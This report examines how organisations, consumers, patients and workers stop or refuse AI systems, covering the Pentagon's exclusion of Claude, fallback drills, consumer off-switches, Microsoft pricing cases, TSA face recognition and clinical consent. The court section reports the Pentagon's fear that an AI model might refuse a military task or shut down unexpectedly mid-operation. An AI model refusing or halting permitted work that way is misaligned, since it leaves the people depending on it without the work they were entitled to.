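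| Certify a replacement system | 12 to 18 months (estimate) | Saunders, in Air Force Times |
| Move Maven to other models | Under six months | Michael, in Vincent |
| Retrain users | No figure, but much longer than the swap | Scientific American |

If Michael is right that Maven moved "months ago", the Pentagon moved it in much less time than Saunders expected. It may have shortened the approvals, since Vincent describes the migration as fast-tracked. Finding a supplier also took almost no time, because OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. An organisation with less control over its approvals would probably take longer. Completing the move also doesn't show that the rebuilt workflows work as well as the old ones.

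A model's usefulness depends partly on what it is connected to, as one official's complaint to Vincent illustrates. The official could do in 20 minutes at home, with a paid Claude account, what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, which did not let users build agents or put AI in their inbox. This is one person's estimate, and removing Claude did not cause the problem. But if the official is right, a better model on the same platform would recover only part of the lost time.

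Retraining is hard to schedule because much of what users have learned is informal. After months with a model, for example, they know which of its outputs need a second look. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies automation bias, told Scientific American of a concern that the bias might rise slightly early in the switch to a new model. Users would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. A deployer that changes models should therefore treat its staff as beginners for a while and check more of their work, even if they have used AI for years.

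### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the courts reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Her ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon itself could still stop using Claude, as Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains.

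On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which is based on a 2018 law about the security of government purchasing. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the decision allowed the Pentagon to continue removing Claude.

Much of that case was about who could stop Claude from working. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might make the model refuse a military task, and the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version for ever. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deliberate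 subversion, not a company's open enforcement of its own terms.

The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude. Reviewing each use might have kept Claude available for tasks that nobody disputed, but it would have been slow and expensive.

Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the decision leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude was still in force then.

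Ordinary deployers face a milder version of the Pentagon's worry. If a provider can remotely update a hospital's CT tool, an update can change what the tool does or stop it from working. The contract should therefore limit what the provider may change or switch off, as well as require notice of updates.

### Testing whether an organisation could stop

An organisation can find out whether it could do without an AI system by trying to work without it. The benefits agency would first list everything that depends on its system. It could easily name the teams that use the system and the software that reads its outputs, but it might overlook the prompts and workflows that staff have built, other suppliers' products that contain the same model, and tasks that nobody remembers how to do by hand. The Pentagon ordered its contractors to assess and report their reliance on Anthropic's products, presumably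 because it had no complete list.

For each item, the agency notes what would replace it, who must approve the replacement, and how long each step takes. Suppose installing another model takes one day, rebuilding the workflows takes 40, getting security approval takes 60, and retraining staff takes 20. If each step has to wait for the one before, the change takes 121 days. Installing the model faster would save less than a day, but getting security approval for a second model in advance would cut the total to 61 days.

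Michael similarly called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake. A second supplier helps only if someone regularly runs real work through its model, since prompts that suit one model may fail on another. A second supplier also doesn't help if both models make the same mistake, or if a court forbids the agency to use any AI for these decisions. In either case, the agency needs people or a simpler system with fixed rules.

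Suppose one office of the agency receives 1,000 cases a day and its caseworkers can handle 300 without the AI. Each day without the system adds 700 cases to the backlog, which reaches 3,500 after five working days. If the AI then takes over all new cases and the caseworkers work only on old ones, they need almost 12 more working days to catch up. In general, the backlog is the number of days the AI is off multiplied by the gap between daily arrivals and daily manual capacity, and the recovery time in days is the backlog divided by the spare daily capacity after the restart.

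The order in which caseworkers decide cases matters as much as how many they decide. If 200 of the 1,000 daily cases are urgent, such as those of people with no money for food, caseworkers can decide all of them on the day they arrive and still have time for 100 others. If 400 are urgent, at least 100 urgent cases will wait every day, and the office cannot safely stop the system for long.

Doing everything by hand would take more than three times the staff. If each caseworker handles 20 cases a day, the office would need 50 caseworkers instead of its current 15. Few agencies would keep 35 extra people on staff in case the system breaks down. They could instead train staff from other departments to step in, or use a fixed rule to renew claims where nothing has changed. If the rule covers 400 cases a day, the backlog grows by 300 a day instead of 700.

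**A day without the system.** These figures are guesses until the office switches the system off for a day. It should choose an ordinary day and decide in advance when to switch the system back on, such as when an urgent claim has waited four hours. A gentler first drill is to hide the system's outputs from caseworkers and later compare their decisions with the system's. This measures how fast and accurate people are without the AI, but other programs still receive the outputs, so the drill would not reveal, for example, that the letter-printing software crashes without them.

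During the full drill, staff should record:

- how long it takes from the order to the last automated decision
- how many claims the stop caught halfway, and what happened to them
- how many claims caseworkers finished by hand, and how many of those a second person found to be wrong
- everything that stopped working but was not on the list of dependencies
- the backlog at the end of the day, and how long it took to clear.

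If caseworkers finish 240 claims instead of the expected 300, the backlog grows by 760 a day, slightly more than planned, and the office can still decide its 200 urgent cases. If they finish 150, the office cannot decide all the urgent cases, but it learns this while it can still turn the system back on.

A one-day drill makes the fallback look better than it is. People can skip their breaks for a day but not for weeks, and the drill may miss a payment run that happens only on the last Friday of the month. Later drills should include a busy period or last several days. They should also include staff who joined after the AI was introduced, since they may never have decided a claim without it.

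If the backlog is larger than claimants could bear, the office has to reduce its dependence on the system before it needs a real stop. It could train more people to step in, or permanently leave some of the daily cases to caseworkers, which costs more but keeps them in practice.

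## Refusing AI features built into consumer products

An organisation that stops using an AI system has to find another way to do the work. Consumers often already had one, because their word processor, browser or phone worked before the provider added AI, but they may be unable to get the old version back.

### Five questions about an off switch

A consumer can really refuse an AI feature only if the answer to all five of these questions is yes:

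1. Can they tell that AI is present?
2. Can they find the control?
3. Does it switch off the whole function?
4. Does it stay off after updates?
5. Can they keep the rest of the product at no extra cost?

Answering the third question requires deciding what counts as AI. Spam filters used machine learning long before today's chatbots existed, and most people who want "no AI" in their email probably want to keep the spam filter. A provider should therefore list what its switch covers.

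Anyone can test whether a product lets users refuse its AI features by asking someone who has never used the product to turn them off without searching the web for help. When that person thinks they have finished, the tester tries to start each feature from the menus, with keyboard shortcuts and by selecting text. The tester tries again after the next major update, and compares the bill with the price of the same product without AI.

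### Copilot in Microsoft 365

Microsoft has added an AI assistant, Copilot, to Microsoft 365, its subscription that includes Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Copilot's on-screen buttons make it easy to notice, but users seem to have more trouble removing it. Morgan reports in *How to remove AI from your life*, published by the British consumer organisation Which? on 1 October 2026, that Copilot is by far the AI feature that members most often ask a Which? support adviser how to remove.

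To turn off Copilot in Word on a personal account, the user goes to File, Options and then Copilot, unticks "Enable Copilot" and restarts the program. The change applies only to Word on that computer, so a person who uses Word, Excel and PowerPoint on two computers has to make it six times. Copilot also appears in Outlook, and Windows 11 may have a separate Copilot app that the user has to uninstall. On a work or school account the option may be missing, because the organisation controls the settings.

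Some newer Windows computers also have Recall, which saves snapshots of the user's activity for the user to search later. It is off unless the user turns it on during setup, but Morgan warns that people can easily agree without realising what it does. Anyone who agreed that way would fail the first question, since they would not know there was anything to refuse.

The only way to find out whether Copilot stays off is to look at the settings again after each major update.

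Microsoft 365 does worst on cost. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an annual Personal plan in the UK costs £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without it. Switching off Copilot in every program does not move a subscriber to the cheaper plan, which Microsoft calls Classic, so anyone who stays on the standard plan still pays £25 a year more. Microsoft no longer offers Classic to new customers.

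### Hiding AI, stopping it and refusing training

A setting that appears to turn off AI may only hide it, or may only limit what the company does with the user's data.

| What the user does | What changes | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the AI button | The feature is out of sight | The feature still works, and the user can open it another way |
| Switches the feature off | The user's program stops running it | Other people's programs can still process what the user sends them |
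| Opts out of training | The company stops using the user's data to improve its models | The feature still works and still processes what the user gives it |

Microsoft warns in its own instructions that removing the Copilot icon from the toolbar does not turn Copilot off. Only the checkbox does that.

People who like an AI feature may still not want the company to train its models on their work. Many AI tools collect data on how people use them by default, according to *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF argues that users should always be able to opt out of training. But opting out of training does not stop a tool from reading a document when someone asks it for a summary.

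Some phones, such as Samsung's Galaxy phones, have a setting that restricts AI to processing data on the phone itself. This may satisfy someone who does not want their photos to leave the phone, but not someone who finds the features annoying.

No setting on a person's own device gives them complete control over whether AI processes what they write or say. Copilot in Outlook can summarise email threads, so a recipient may use it on a message from someone who has switched it off. If the organiser of a Microsoft Teams meeting has an AI assistant take notes, the assistant will process what a participant says even if that participant has disabled every AI feature on their own computer. The participant can only ask the organiser to turn it off, stay silent or leave.

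### Browsers, search engines and phones

Mozilla's Firefox browser has the simplest control of the products compared here. One switch turns off all its AI features, and users who want to keep some can turn off the others individually. Mozilla planned to include AI-powered tab grouping in a redesign in autumn 2026. Users who had already turned everything off could then check whether the switch also covers new features.

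Microsoft is testing a switch in Edge Canary, an early test version of its browser, that disables AI features that run on the user's own computer. Vivek (2026) reports in *Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge’s AI* that it is unclear exactly what the switch turns off. If it covers only those features, any that send text to Microsoft's servers would keep working.

Microsoft offers a browser extension that disables Copilot's answers in its search engine, Bing, and leaves the traditional results. *Microsoft finally realizes not everyone wants Copilot AI in Bing Search* (Okemwa, 2026) reports that Jordi Ribas, who leads Microsoft's search business, presented the extension in June 2026 with the comment that "not everyone wants AI for everything". Users have to hear about the extension before they can install it, and they cannot tell from the results page whether it stops Bing from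 writing an answer or only hides the answer. The difference matters to someone who objects to the electricity that AI uses, but not to someone who just dislikes the clutter.

Google has no off switch for AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, according to *How to wipe AI from your life* (Schulz, 2026). Adding "-AI" to a search removes most of them, but the user has to type it every time. The search engine DuckDuckGo has a switch for its AI features and a separate web address for searching without them.

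Switching products to avoid AI features is easier for some products than for others. Changing search engines takes a minute and costs nothing. Leaving a messaging app means persuading friends and family to leave too, and leaving a word processor may mean converting years of files.

Schulz describes an iPhone owner who found one morning in November 2026 that the phone had updated itself overnight. It now summarised text messages and suggested replies, and the owner wanted neither. The controls for these features are in the content and privacy restrictions menu under Screen Time, where few people would think to look. People who have not yet installed the update can avoid the features by turning off automatic updates, but they may then miss security fixes. Leaving known security holes in a phone is a large risk to take to avoid message summaries, and Apple could make it unnecessary by delivering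 security fixes separately from new AI features.

| Product | Control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, personal account | A checkbox in each program | The user must repeat it on every computer, and the price stays the same |
| Firefox | One switch, or one for each feature | The user has to look for it in the settings |
| Edge | A switch in a test version | Its scope is unclear |
| Bing | A browser extension | The user has to find and install it |
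| Google Search | None for AI Overviews | Typing "-AI" works only for one search, and not always |
| DuckDuckGo | One switch, or a separate address | Google users have to change search engines |
| iPhone | Settings under Screen Time | An update can add features before the user has a chance to refuse |
| Samsung Galaxy | A switch for each feature | The user has to turn them off one by one |

### How interfaces push AI features

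Users who don't want AI also have to deal with screens that keep offering it. In *Imposing AI*, the design researchers Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected 90 screenshots and descriptions over four months from September 2024, covering 53 programs and apps that had previously worked without generative AI. They found some examples themselves and got others from colleagues, friends, family and social media. They sorted the examples by strategy and compared the strategies with an existing catalogue of *deceptive patterns*, which are design choices that steer people towards what benefits the company.

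AI features often occupied the best places on the screen. In Notion, a note-taking program, they took up nearly a third of a toolbar. Meta added its AI assistant to WhatsApp's search bar, which people had used to find contacts and conversations. Snapchat users could not remove the app's assistant, which stayed above their conversations with friends even if they never used it.

Some AI features got in the way of ordinary work. In Notion, pressing the space bar could open the AI assistant, while every other command required a slash, which people are less likely to type by accident. The search engine Qwant put a large AI answer above its normal results. It called this a "flash" response, but the answer appeared long after the results did.

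Companies also turned on AI features without asking users. Strava, an app that records runs and bike rides, added AI comments on users' workouts with no way to switch them off. New databases in Notion came with an AI summary field that users could "ignore" but, unlike other fields, could not delete.

When companies did let users decline, they often offered "maybe later" or "ignore for the moment" and rarely a firm "no", which gives the company a reason to ask again. Users of the social network X had to go through five steps to keep their data out of AI training.

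Beignon and colleagues looked for AI that companies were pushing on users, so their collection cannot show how common these patterns are, which is why they give no percentages. The study did not compare AI with other new features, most of which companies promote too. Some of the examples may have changed since 2024. Still, the examples show how a product can include an off switch yet wear down people who want to turn the AI off.

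Beignon and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns are not deceptive in the usual sense, because users know they are using AI and do not, for instance, buy something by mistake. Their main objection is environmental. They argue that companies are creating demand for a technology that uses a lot of energy, and that people who prefer to do without it should be able to keep the software they chose.

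### Why few people used Firefox's switch

Mozilla added a switch to turn off Firefox's AI features after users complained about them. By June 2026, only 1% of users had turned off all the AI features and another 3% had turned off some, according to The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it*. Firefox has around 200 million monthly users, so these shares are about two million and six million people.

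The Next Web concludes that people "wanted the option" but "did not want to use it". This does not follow from the figures, because the people who complained may be the same ones who used the switch. Two million people are more than enough to produce a large number of complaints.

At least three explanations could account for the 1%. Most users may not mind the AI. They may mind but leave the settings alone, as people often do. Or they may not know that the switch exists. The share of users who use the switch equals the share who want all AI off, times the fraction of them who know about the switch, times the fraction of those who bother to use it. The table uses invented numbers to show that each explanation can produce the same result.

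| Explanation | Want all AI off | Of those, know about the switch | Of those, use it | Share of all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people don't mind | 2% | 70% | 70% | 1% |
| People leave the default alone | 20% | 70% | 7% | 1% |
| Few people know about the switch | 20% | 7% | 70% | 1% |

The 3% who turned off only some features are evidence for the first explanation. They found and used the controls but kept some of the AI, perhaps because they liked features such as translation. They made up about three quarters of the people who changed these settings. Their choice is weaker evidence about the 96% who changed nothing and may never have opened the menu.

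Other evidence suggests many people do mind. Vargas (2026), in *You can stop using AI*, reports a UK survey in which people were deliberately limiting their use of AI, while most believed avoiding exposure to it had become difficult or impossible. The questions Which? receives about Copilot suggest that some people want AI gone but cannot find the control. Neither source covers Firefox users specifically. People who contact a support service are not typical, and a person who limits their use of chatbots may still be happy to have a browser translate a page.

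Mozilla could test this by showing a random group of new users a screen with two equally prominent buttons, one to keep the AI features and one to turn them all off. The first explanation would be right if about 2% turned them off, and wrong if 20% did. Mozilla could then tell a second random group where to find the switch, without asking them to choose. If hardly anyone in that group used it, the default would be the main obstacle, but if many did, the problem would be that people had not known about the switch.

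Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, Mozilla's chief executive, thinks giving people the choice to turn off AI features matters more than the percentage who do. This is reasonable, since the switch doesn't affect people who ignore it, and low use would be a poor reason for another company not to offer one. But a provider that wants to know what its users prefer has to ask them, because people may leave a default unchanged either because they like it or because they have never noticed it.

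There is also a case for leaving AI on by default. If a browser hid its translation feature until users looked for it, many who would benefit would never find it. A setup screen that asks every user once and remembers the answer would avoid both problems and take each person only a few seconds.

### The cheaper Microsoft 365 plan

Consumer regulators in three countries are examining how Microsoft told customers about Copilot and the price increase that came with it. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) has gone furthest, suing Microsoft in the Federal Court in October 2025 and alleging that the company had misled about 2.7 million customers.

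Microsoft added Copilot to Australian Personal and Family plans on 31 October 2024. Existing subscribers would pay more from their next renewal, with the annual price rising from A$109 to A$159 for Personal plans and from A$139 to A$179 for Family plans. Microsoft told them in two emails and a blog post. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, none of these mentioned that subscribers could keep their existing features at the old price, without Copilot, by moving to a Classic plan. To see that offer, subscribers had to go to their account, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page.

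The ACCC gives the example of a subscriber whose Personal plan was due to renew on 19 April 2025. Microsoft emailed them in January about the AI features and the new price. It emailed again on 13 April to say it would charge A$159 unless they cancelled at least two days before the renewal date, which left four days. Most people who depend on Word would be reluctant to press "Cancel" without knowing what would happen.

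If all 2.7 million customers renewed for a year at the higher price, they paid between A$108 million and A$135 million extra in total, depending on how many had each plan. The loss caused by Microsoft's wording would be smaller, because some customers wanted Copilot and others would have stayed on the standard plan anyway. The ACCC believes many would have chosen Classic if they had known about it.

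Microsoft apologised ten days after the ACCC's court filing. In a statement and an email to subscribers, Microsoft (2025) admitted that it "could have been clearer" about the plan without AI and that it had fallen short of its standards. It offered to refund the difference in price to subscribers who received the email and moved to the Classic plan by 31 December 2025. The refund would be about A$60 for someone who had paid monthly for a Personal plan for a year. Subscribers who did nothing stayed on the more expensive plan.

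The email also said that Classic includes security updates but may not get new features, and that subscribers must keep recurring billing on to continue using it. Microsoft knows how many people switched after reading the email. That number would be good evidence of how many had wanted a plan without AI, although the refund gave them an extra reason to switch and some people never open such emails.

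An apology is not an admission that the company broke the law, and Microsoft is contesting the case. It accepts that the emails and the blog post did not mention Classic. Its defence, as summarised in Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), by an Australian law firm, makes several arguments:

- Subscribers pay for software that keeps changing, so adding Copilot was a normal part of the product.
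- Classic was a "retention offer", a temporary deal for people who were about to leave, and Microsoft did not have to advertise it to everyone.
- The emails told subscribers how to manage or cancel their subscriptions.
- A support article and another blog post in January 2025 did mention Classic.
- Microsoft's Australian subsidiary only resells the product and did not write the messages.

Maddocks expects Microsoft to have difficulty with its main arguments. Australian courts consider the overall impression a message gives an ordinary reader, and these emails suggested that subscribers could only pay more or cancel. A blog post that most subscribers never saw may not correct that impression. The argument about changing software explains why Microsoft added Copilot, but not why it left the cheaper plan out of the emails. By July 2026, Microsoft had filed its defence but the court had not ruled.

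The Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened an investigation on 26 June 2026 because it is concerned that Microsoft gave customers the information in fragments and moved them to a more expensive plan by default unless they withdrew. It suspects this may be an "aggressive practice", meaning one that unduly restricts consumers' freedom to choose. Calatayud reports in *Microsoft Probed in Italy Over Pricing of AI Bundles* that Microsoft said it is committed to complying with Italian consumer law and will cooperate.

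The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its own case on 27 July 2026 to examine whether Microsoft's messages before renewal were misleading, and whether customers had the key facts about the plans and prices before they decided. The CMA has made no finding and plans to publish an update by the end of the year, according to its *Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft said it was reviewing the CMA's claims in detail and was committed to "working constructively" with the regulator, according to Reuters' *UK regulator investigates whether Microsoft misled personal and family customers*.

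The CMA is relying on existing consumer law. New British rules on subscription contracts will not take effect until spring 2027, according to TLT's *CMA launch consumer protection investigation into Microsoft 365 subscriptions*.

Even if the regulators win all three cases, consumers may not gain a right to software without AI. The Australian and British cases are about what Microsoft told its customers. They could force companies to be open about AI and its price, which would help with the first two questions of the test and with the comparison of costs. But a company that never offered a plan without AI could comply by clearly announcing the new feature and price, leaving customers to accept both or go elsewhere. The Italian case goes further because it also covers Microsoft's decision to upgrade customers by default. If the Italian authority upholds that concern, companies might have to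 get customers' agreement before moving them to a more expensive plan with AI, though they still might not have to keep the old plan on sale.

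## Refusing AI at work, in care and in official decisions

A consumer who dislikes the AI in a search engine can use another one, but a traveller at a security checkpoint, a patient in a scanner or a courier whose app allocates the work usually has no such choice. To refuse, they need to know about the AI, be able to keep it out of their case, have an alternative, and be able to bear any loss of time, money or goodwill that results.

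### Face recognition at US airports

By May 2025, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport security, was using software at more than 250 airports to compare travellers' faces with their ID photos. According to TSA's *Facial recognition technology*, travellers may decline to be photographed and have an officer check their identity without face recognition, which should take no longer and does not lose them their place in line. TSA's *How do passengers know they are not required to participate?* adds that signs, screens and officers tell travellers about this right.

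Travellers give a different account in *Comply to Fly?* by Buolamwini, Raman and Dean (2025), which analyses 420 survey responses about trips through 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. They wrote it for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful uses of AI.

| Step | What travellers reported |
|---|---|
| Learning of the right | 233 of 420 saw no sign about it, and only four said an officer asked for their consent |
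| Asking | 237 asked to opt out. Of the 174 who did not, 83 did not know they could, 48 said the scan came before they had a chance, and 35 felt uncomfortable asking |
| Getting the alternative | 195 of the 237 succeeded, 29 did not, and 13 were unsure |
| Cost | 56 said an officer pressured or discouraged them, and 23 said officers gave them false information, for example that the scan was mandatory |

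These figures cannot show what share of all travellers refuse, because the League had been telling people about the right to opt out and people who had a bad experience were probably more likely to respond. A Washington Post reporter could not verify the accounts, but the reporter's article, carried by Newsday, quotes a federal privacy watchdog's finding that officers "may not be uniformly implementing this opt-out policy". In 2023 an officer wrongly told US senator Jeff Merkley that declining would cause significant delays, according to Biometric Update's *Lawmakers target TSA facial recognition expansion*.

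TSA could measure refusals of face recognition by having officers record every manual check and the reason for it. Even if most travellers who ask for a manual check get one, that success rate would not account for those who never learn that they can ask. The Regulatory Review's *TSA Facial Recognition Raises Traveler Rights Concerns* describes signs that use the term "biometric identity technology", which many travellers would not recognise as meaning face recognition.

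Miller (2026), in *You don't have to let TSA scan your face*, found in late November that travellers could still opt out, almost certainly without major repercussions. The best time to ask is before stepping up to the camera, since 29 of the League's respondents said officers told them it was too late to opt out. Even travellers who ask early could be captured before they reach the desk, as ten respondents noticed cameras pointing at the queue.

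Travellers have little information for deciding whether to refuse facial recognition. *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial* (Cope and Ladun, 2026) reports that a government audit found a "significant weakness" in how the technology protects passengers' data, but the details are classified.

A bipartisan Senate bill would have made officers check IDs by eye unless a traveller chose face recognition (Biometric Update, *Clash over TSA biometric expansion heats up as privacy bill derailed*). The 83 people who did not know they could opt out would not have needed to. Airlines objected that the bill would slow travel and jeopardise security (HSToday, *Airline Industry Lobbies Against Bill That Would Restrict TSA Use*), and the bill stalled in committee. TSA is now introducing automated gates (Liang, 2026, *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs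 for air travel*). If a gate replaces the officer at the desk, travellers who decline face recognition will need another officer nearby.

### When the match fails in India's Aadhaar system

Some people who are willing to use the AI still need the alternative. Buolamwini and colleagues cite government figures for TSA's matching software, which did worst with people from West Africa, wrongly rejecting 0.21% of genuine matches, or about 2,100 in every million.

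The problem is much larger in India, where the Aadhaar system links a 12-digit number to each person's fingerprints, iris scans and photo. Many poor households must pass a fingerprint check to collect subsidised grain. The check can fail because manual work and age wear fingerprints down, or because the scanner has no internet connection. In 2018 the head of the agency that runs Aadhaar told India's Supreme Court that checks for government services succeeded 88% of the time, which means about one in eight failed.

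Under instructions that the agency issued in 2017, if a check fails, the shop should try other methods, such as an iris scan or a one-time code sent to a phone. If those fail too, it should hand over the grain and record the exception. But a household may have no registered phone, and the shopkeeper may refuse to use the paper record or tell the family to try again tomorrow. Coming back can mean losing a day's wages, which can be worth more than the grain.

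The economists Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar studied these checks in the state of Jharkhand, where the government phased them in at random. At first the checks did not substantially reduce theft of grain, and they cut the value of benefits by about 10% for people who had not registered an Aadhaar number beforehand. Later, the government used the transaction records to decide how much grain to send to each shop. Theft then fell sharply, but genuine beneficiaries also received less. This is the same trade-off between missed errors and false alarms, and here a false alarm means a family doesn't get its food.

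A working exception procedure therefore needs someone on site with authority to approve exceptions, a method that does not depend on the same scanner or network, and a rule that people receive the benefit before officials investigate. Officials should also count the exceptions at each shop, because none may mean that staff are turning people away and hundreds may mean that they are stealing grain.

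### Consent to AI note-taking

Many doctors now use software that records a consultation and drafts the medical notes. This is one of the easiest medical uses of AI to refuse, because the doctor can turn off the recording and type the notes instead.

HTN's *Ambient AI study shows patients likely to self-censor* (2026) describes a 2024 study of consent to AI note-taking, with 18 clinicians and 103 patients at a large urban health centre. About 75% of patients were comfortable with AI note-taking, rising to about 82% when they had basic information about it. These figures measure attitudes, so they do not show how many patients would refuse when their own doctor asked.

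Patients also said they were more likely to hold back about mental health, sexual health or illegal activity. A patient who agrees to the recording but doesn't mention taking drugs would count as a success in the clinic's consent figures, but the doctor might prescribe something dangerous. According to TechTarget's *How to request patient consent for using ambient listening*, the researchers recommended asking for consent at several points and letting patients accept recording for some kinds of visit and not others. A doctor could also offer to pause the recording before a sensitive question.

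How a clinic asks for consent affects how free the patient is to refuse. It is hard to say no to a doctor who has already started recording, so the clinic could ask in the appointment message and have the doctor confirm the answer. Physicians Practice (2026) offers a script for the doctor to read before handing over a consent form. It also warns that speech recognition makes more errors with African American patients, and that disadvantaged groups are more likely to opt out. Clinics should therefore keep track of who declines. If most of them have accents that the software misunderstands, the records show a fault in the software as well as the patients' preferences.

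Records of consent can be unreliable. A proposed class action filed in November 2025 alleges that Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, recorded patients without their consent and that its AI-drafted notes included statements that they had agreed. If this is true, an auditor who checked only the notes would have wrongly concluded that the patients had consented.

### AI inside the scanner and the record system

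It is much harder to decline AI in diagnosis. The survey at one imaging centre found that most patients wanted the option to opt out, but patients who want the option may not use it. There are no refusals to count where hospitals do not disclose AI or offer a choice. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, but this requirement does not oblige them to provide a diagnosis without it.

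How hard it is to refuse an AI tool depends on where it is used in the process. A hospital's scanner, for example, typically sends every head scan to the CT tool automatically. To exclude one patient, someone must enter the refusal in the booking system before the scan, and the software that forwards the images must be able to read it. A radiologist who ignores the tool's flag keeps the AI out of the diagnosis, but the tool has still processed the scan and may have moved it in the queue.

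Some scanners use AI to build the image from the raw signals, so the radiologist has no image made without AI to read. Staff may be able to produce one with an older method, but it may be blurred if they shortened the scan because the AI needs less data. The patient would therefore have to refuse before the scan and might spend longer in the machine. Refusal is also difficult when a record system calculates a risk score for every patient in the background, because hiding the score from one nurse does not stop the calculation.

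When a patient refuses AI, the hospital should ask what they object to. Someone who fears a wrong diagnosis may be satisfied if a radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's output. Someone who objects to a company receiving the images needs the hospital not to send them. The hospital should say which of these it can do, since a form that promises "no AI" would be false if the scanner uses AI to produce the image.

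### Three kinds of refusal at work

Workers need different kinds of protection for refusing to use an AI tool, overriding its output, and objecting to being managed by it.

Most American employees can lose their jobs for refusing to use an AI tool. In 2025 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had fired engineers who had no good reason for failing to sign up for AI coding tools within a week. A union contract can prevent this. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with Hollywood studios, for example, bars studios from requiring writers to use AI software. Refusal is easier to accommodate from a writer than from a call-centre worker who can see customer records only through an AI system.

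Discontent with AI at work seems to be growing. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to filter Reddit for posts on harms from AI, and it selected about 575,000. Complaints that employers had adopted AI too early rose between January 2025 and June 2026. However, Reddit's users are younger and more educated than the public, and in a test, about 30% of the posts the filter selected were not about AI harms. Complaining online is also far less risky than refusing a manager's instruction.

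In 2023 the Wall Street Journal described a cancer nurse in California whose hospital's software warned that a patient might have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The nurse thought the warning was wrong because leukaemia can produce the same blood results. Hospital rules allowed nurses to override the warning only with a doctor's approval, and a nurse who turned out to be wrong could be disciplined, so most people would follow the software.

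Disagreements between nurses and software may be common. National Nurses United, a US union, surveyed about 2,300 nurses in early 2024. Among those whose employers used software to score how ill patients were, 69% said their own assessments differed from the software's. The union campaigns for limits on AI, and the survey does not show who was right.

Nurses have begun to bargain over the use of AI. About 15,000 nurses in New York City went on strike in January 2026, and their union said the contracts that ended the strike included safeguards on AI. Whether such safeguards protect a nurse who overrides an AI system depends on their wording. A strong clause would let a nurse act first and explain afterwards, forbid discipline for a reasonable override that proves wrong, and give nurses a role in reviewing overrides. The number of overrides and grievances under the new contracts would be the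 best evidence of whether nurses can use these safeguards.

**Refusing to be managed by AI.** One courier cannot easily opt out of software that divides deliveries among hundreds of people, so laws have concentrated on the most serious decisions, such as dismissal. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. It gives workers a right to a written explanation and a review, with a reply within two weeks. It also protects the people who oversee these systems from dismissal or discipline for doing that job.

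EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so it is too early to know how many workers will get their accounts back. Seattle has had a similar rule for app-based workers since January 2025. Companies must have a person review each deactivation and usually give 14 days' notice, during which the worker can challenge the decision and keep earning. In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required human review of automated decisions to discipline or dismiss employees in general, but the governor vetoed it.

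### Asking for a human review

People who learn about an automated decision only after it goes against them can still ask a person to review it. The request should identify the decision, state which fact is wrong, and include evidence, such as a payslip, because a general plea to reconsider leaves the reviewer with nothing to check except the system's own output. It should also ask for a reviewer who has the power to change the result.

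The deadlines depend on the kind of decision:

- **Credit.** A US lender must generally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of a completed application, and must give the main reasons or explain how to get them. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the applicant can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute any errors. This can correct the data, but it does not entitle the applicant to have a loan officer reconsider.
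- **Benefits.** Someone who loses US food benefits has 90 days to request a hearing. To keep receiving benefits in the meantime, they usually have to ask before the cut takes effect, which may be only ten days after the notice. They may have to repay the money if they lose.
- **Hiring.** A rejected applicant in the US usually receives no reasons, and so has nothing specific to dispute.

In the EU, an organisation normally has one month to answer a request for human intervention in an automated decision.

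Figures on how many people request a review of an automated lending or hiring decision are hard to find. Health insurance has better data, though the data do not separate decisions made with AI from others. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that private Medicare plans for older Americans refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the decisions they reconsidered.

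For every 1,000 refusals, that means about 117 appeals and 96 reversals. Nobody appealed the other 883. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among those 883 is probably well below 82%. But even if only a quarter of them were wrong, about 220 mistakes would go uncorrected, more than twice the number corrected on appeal.

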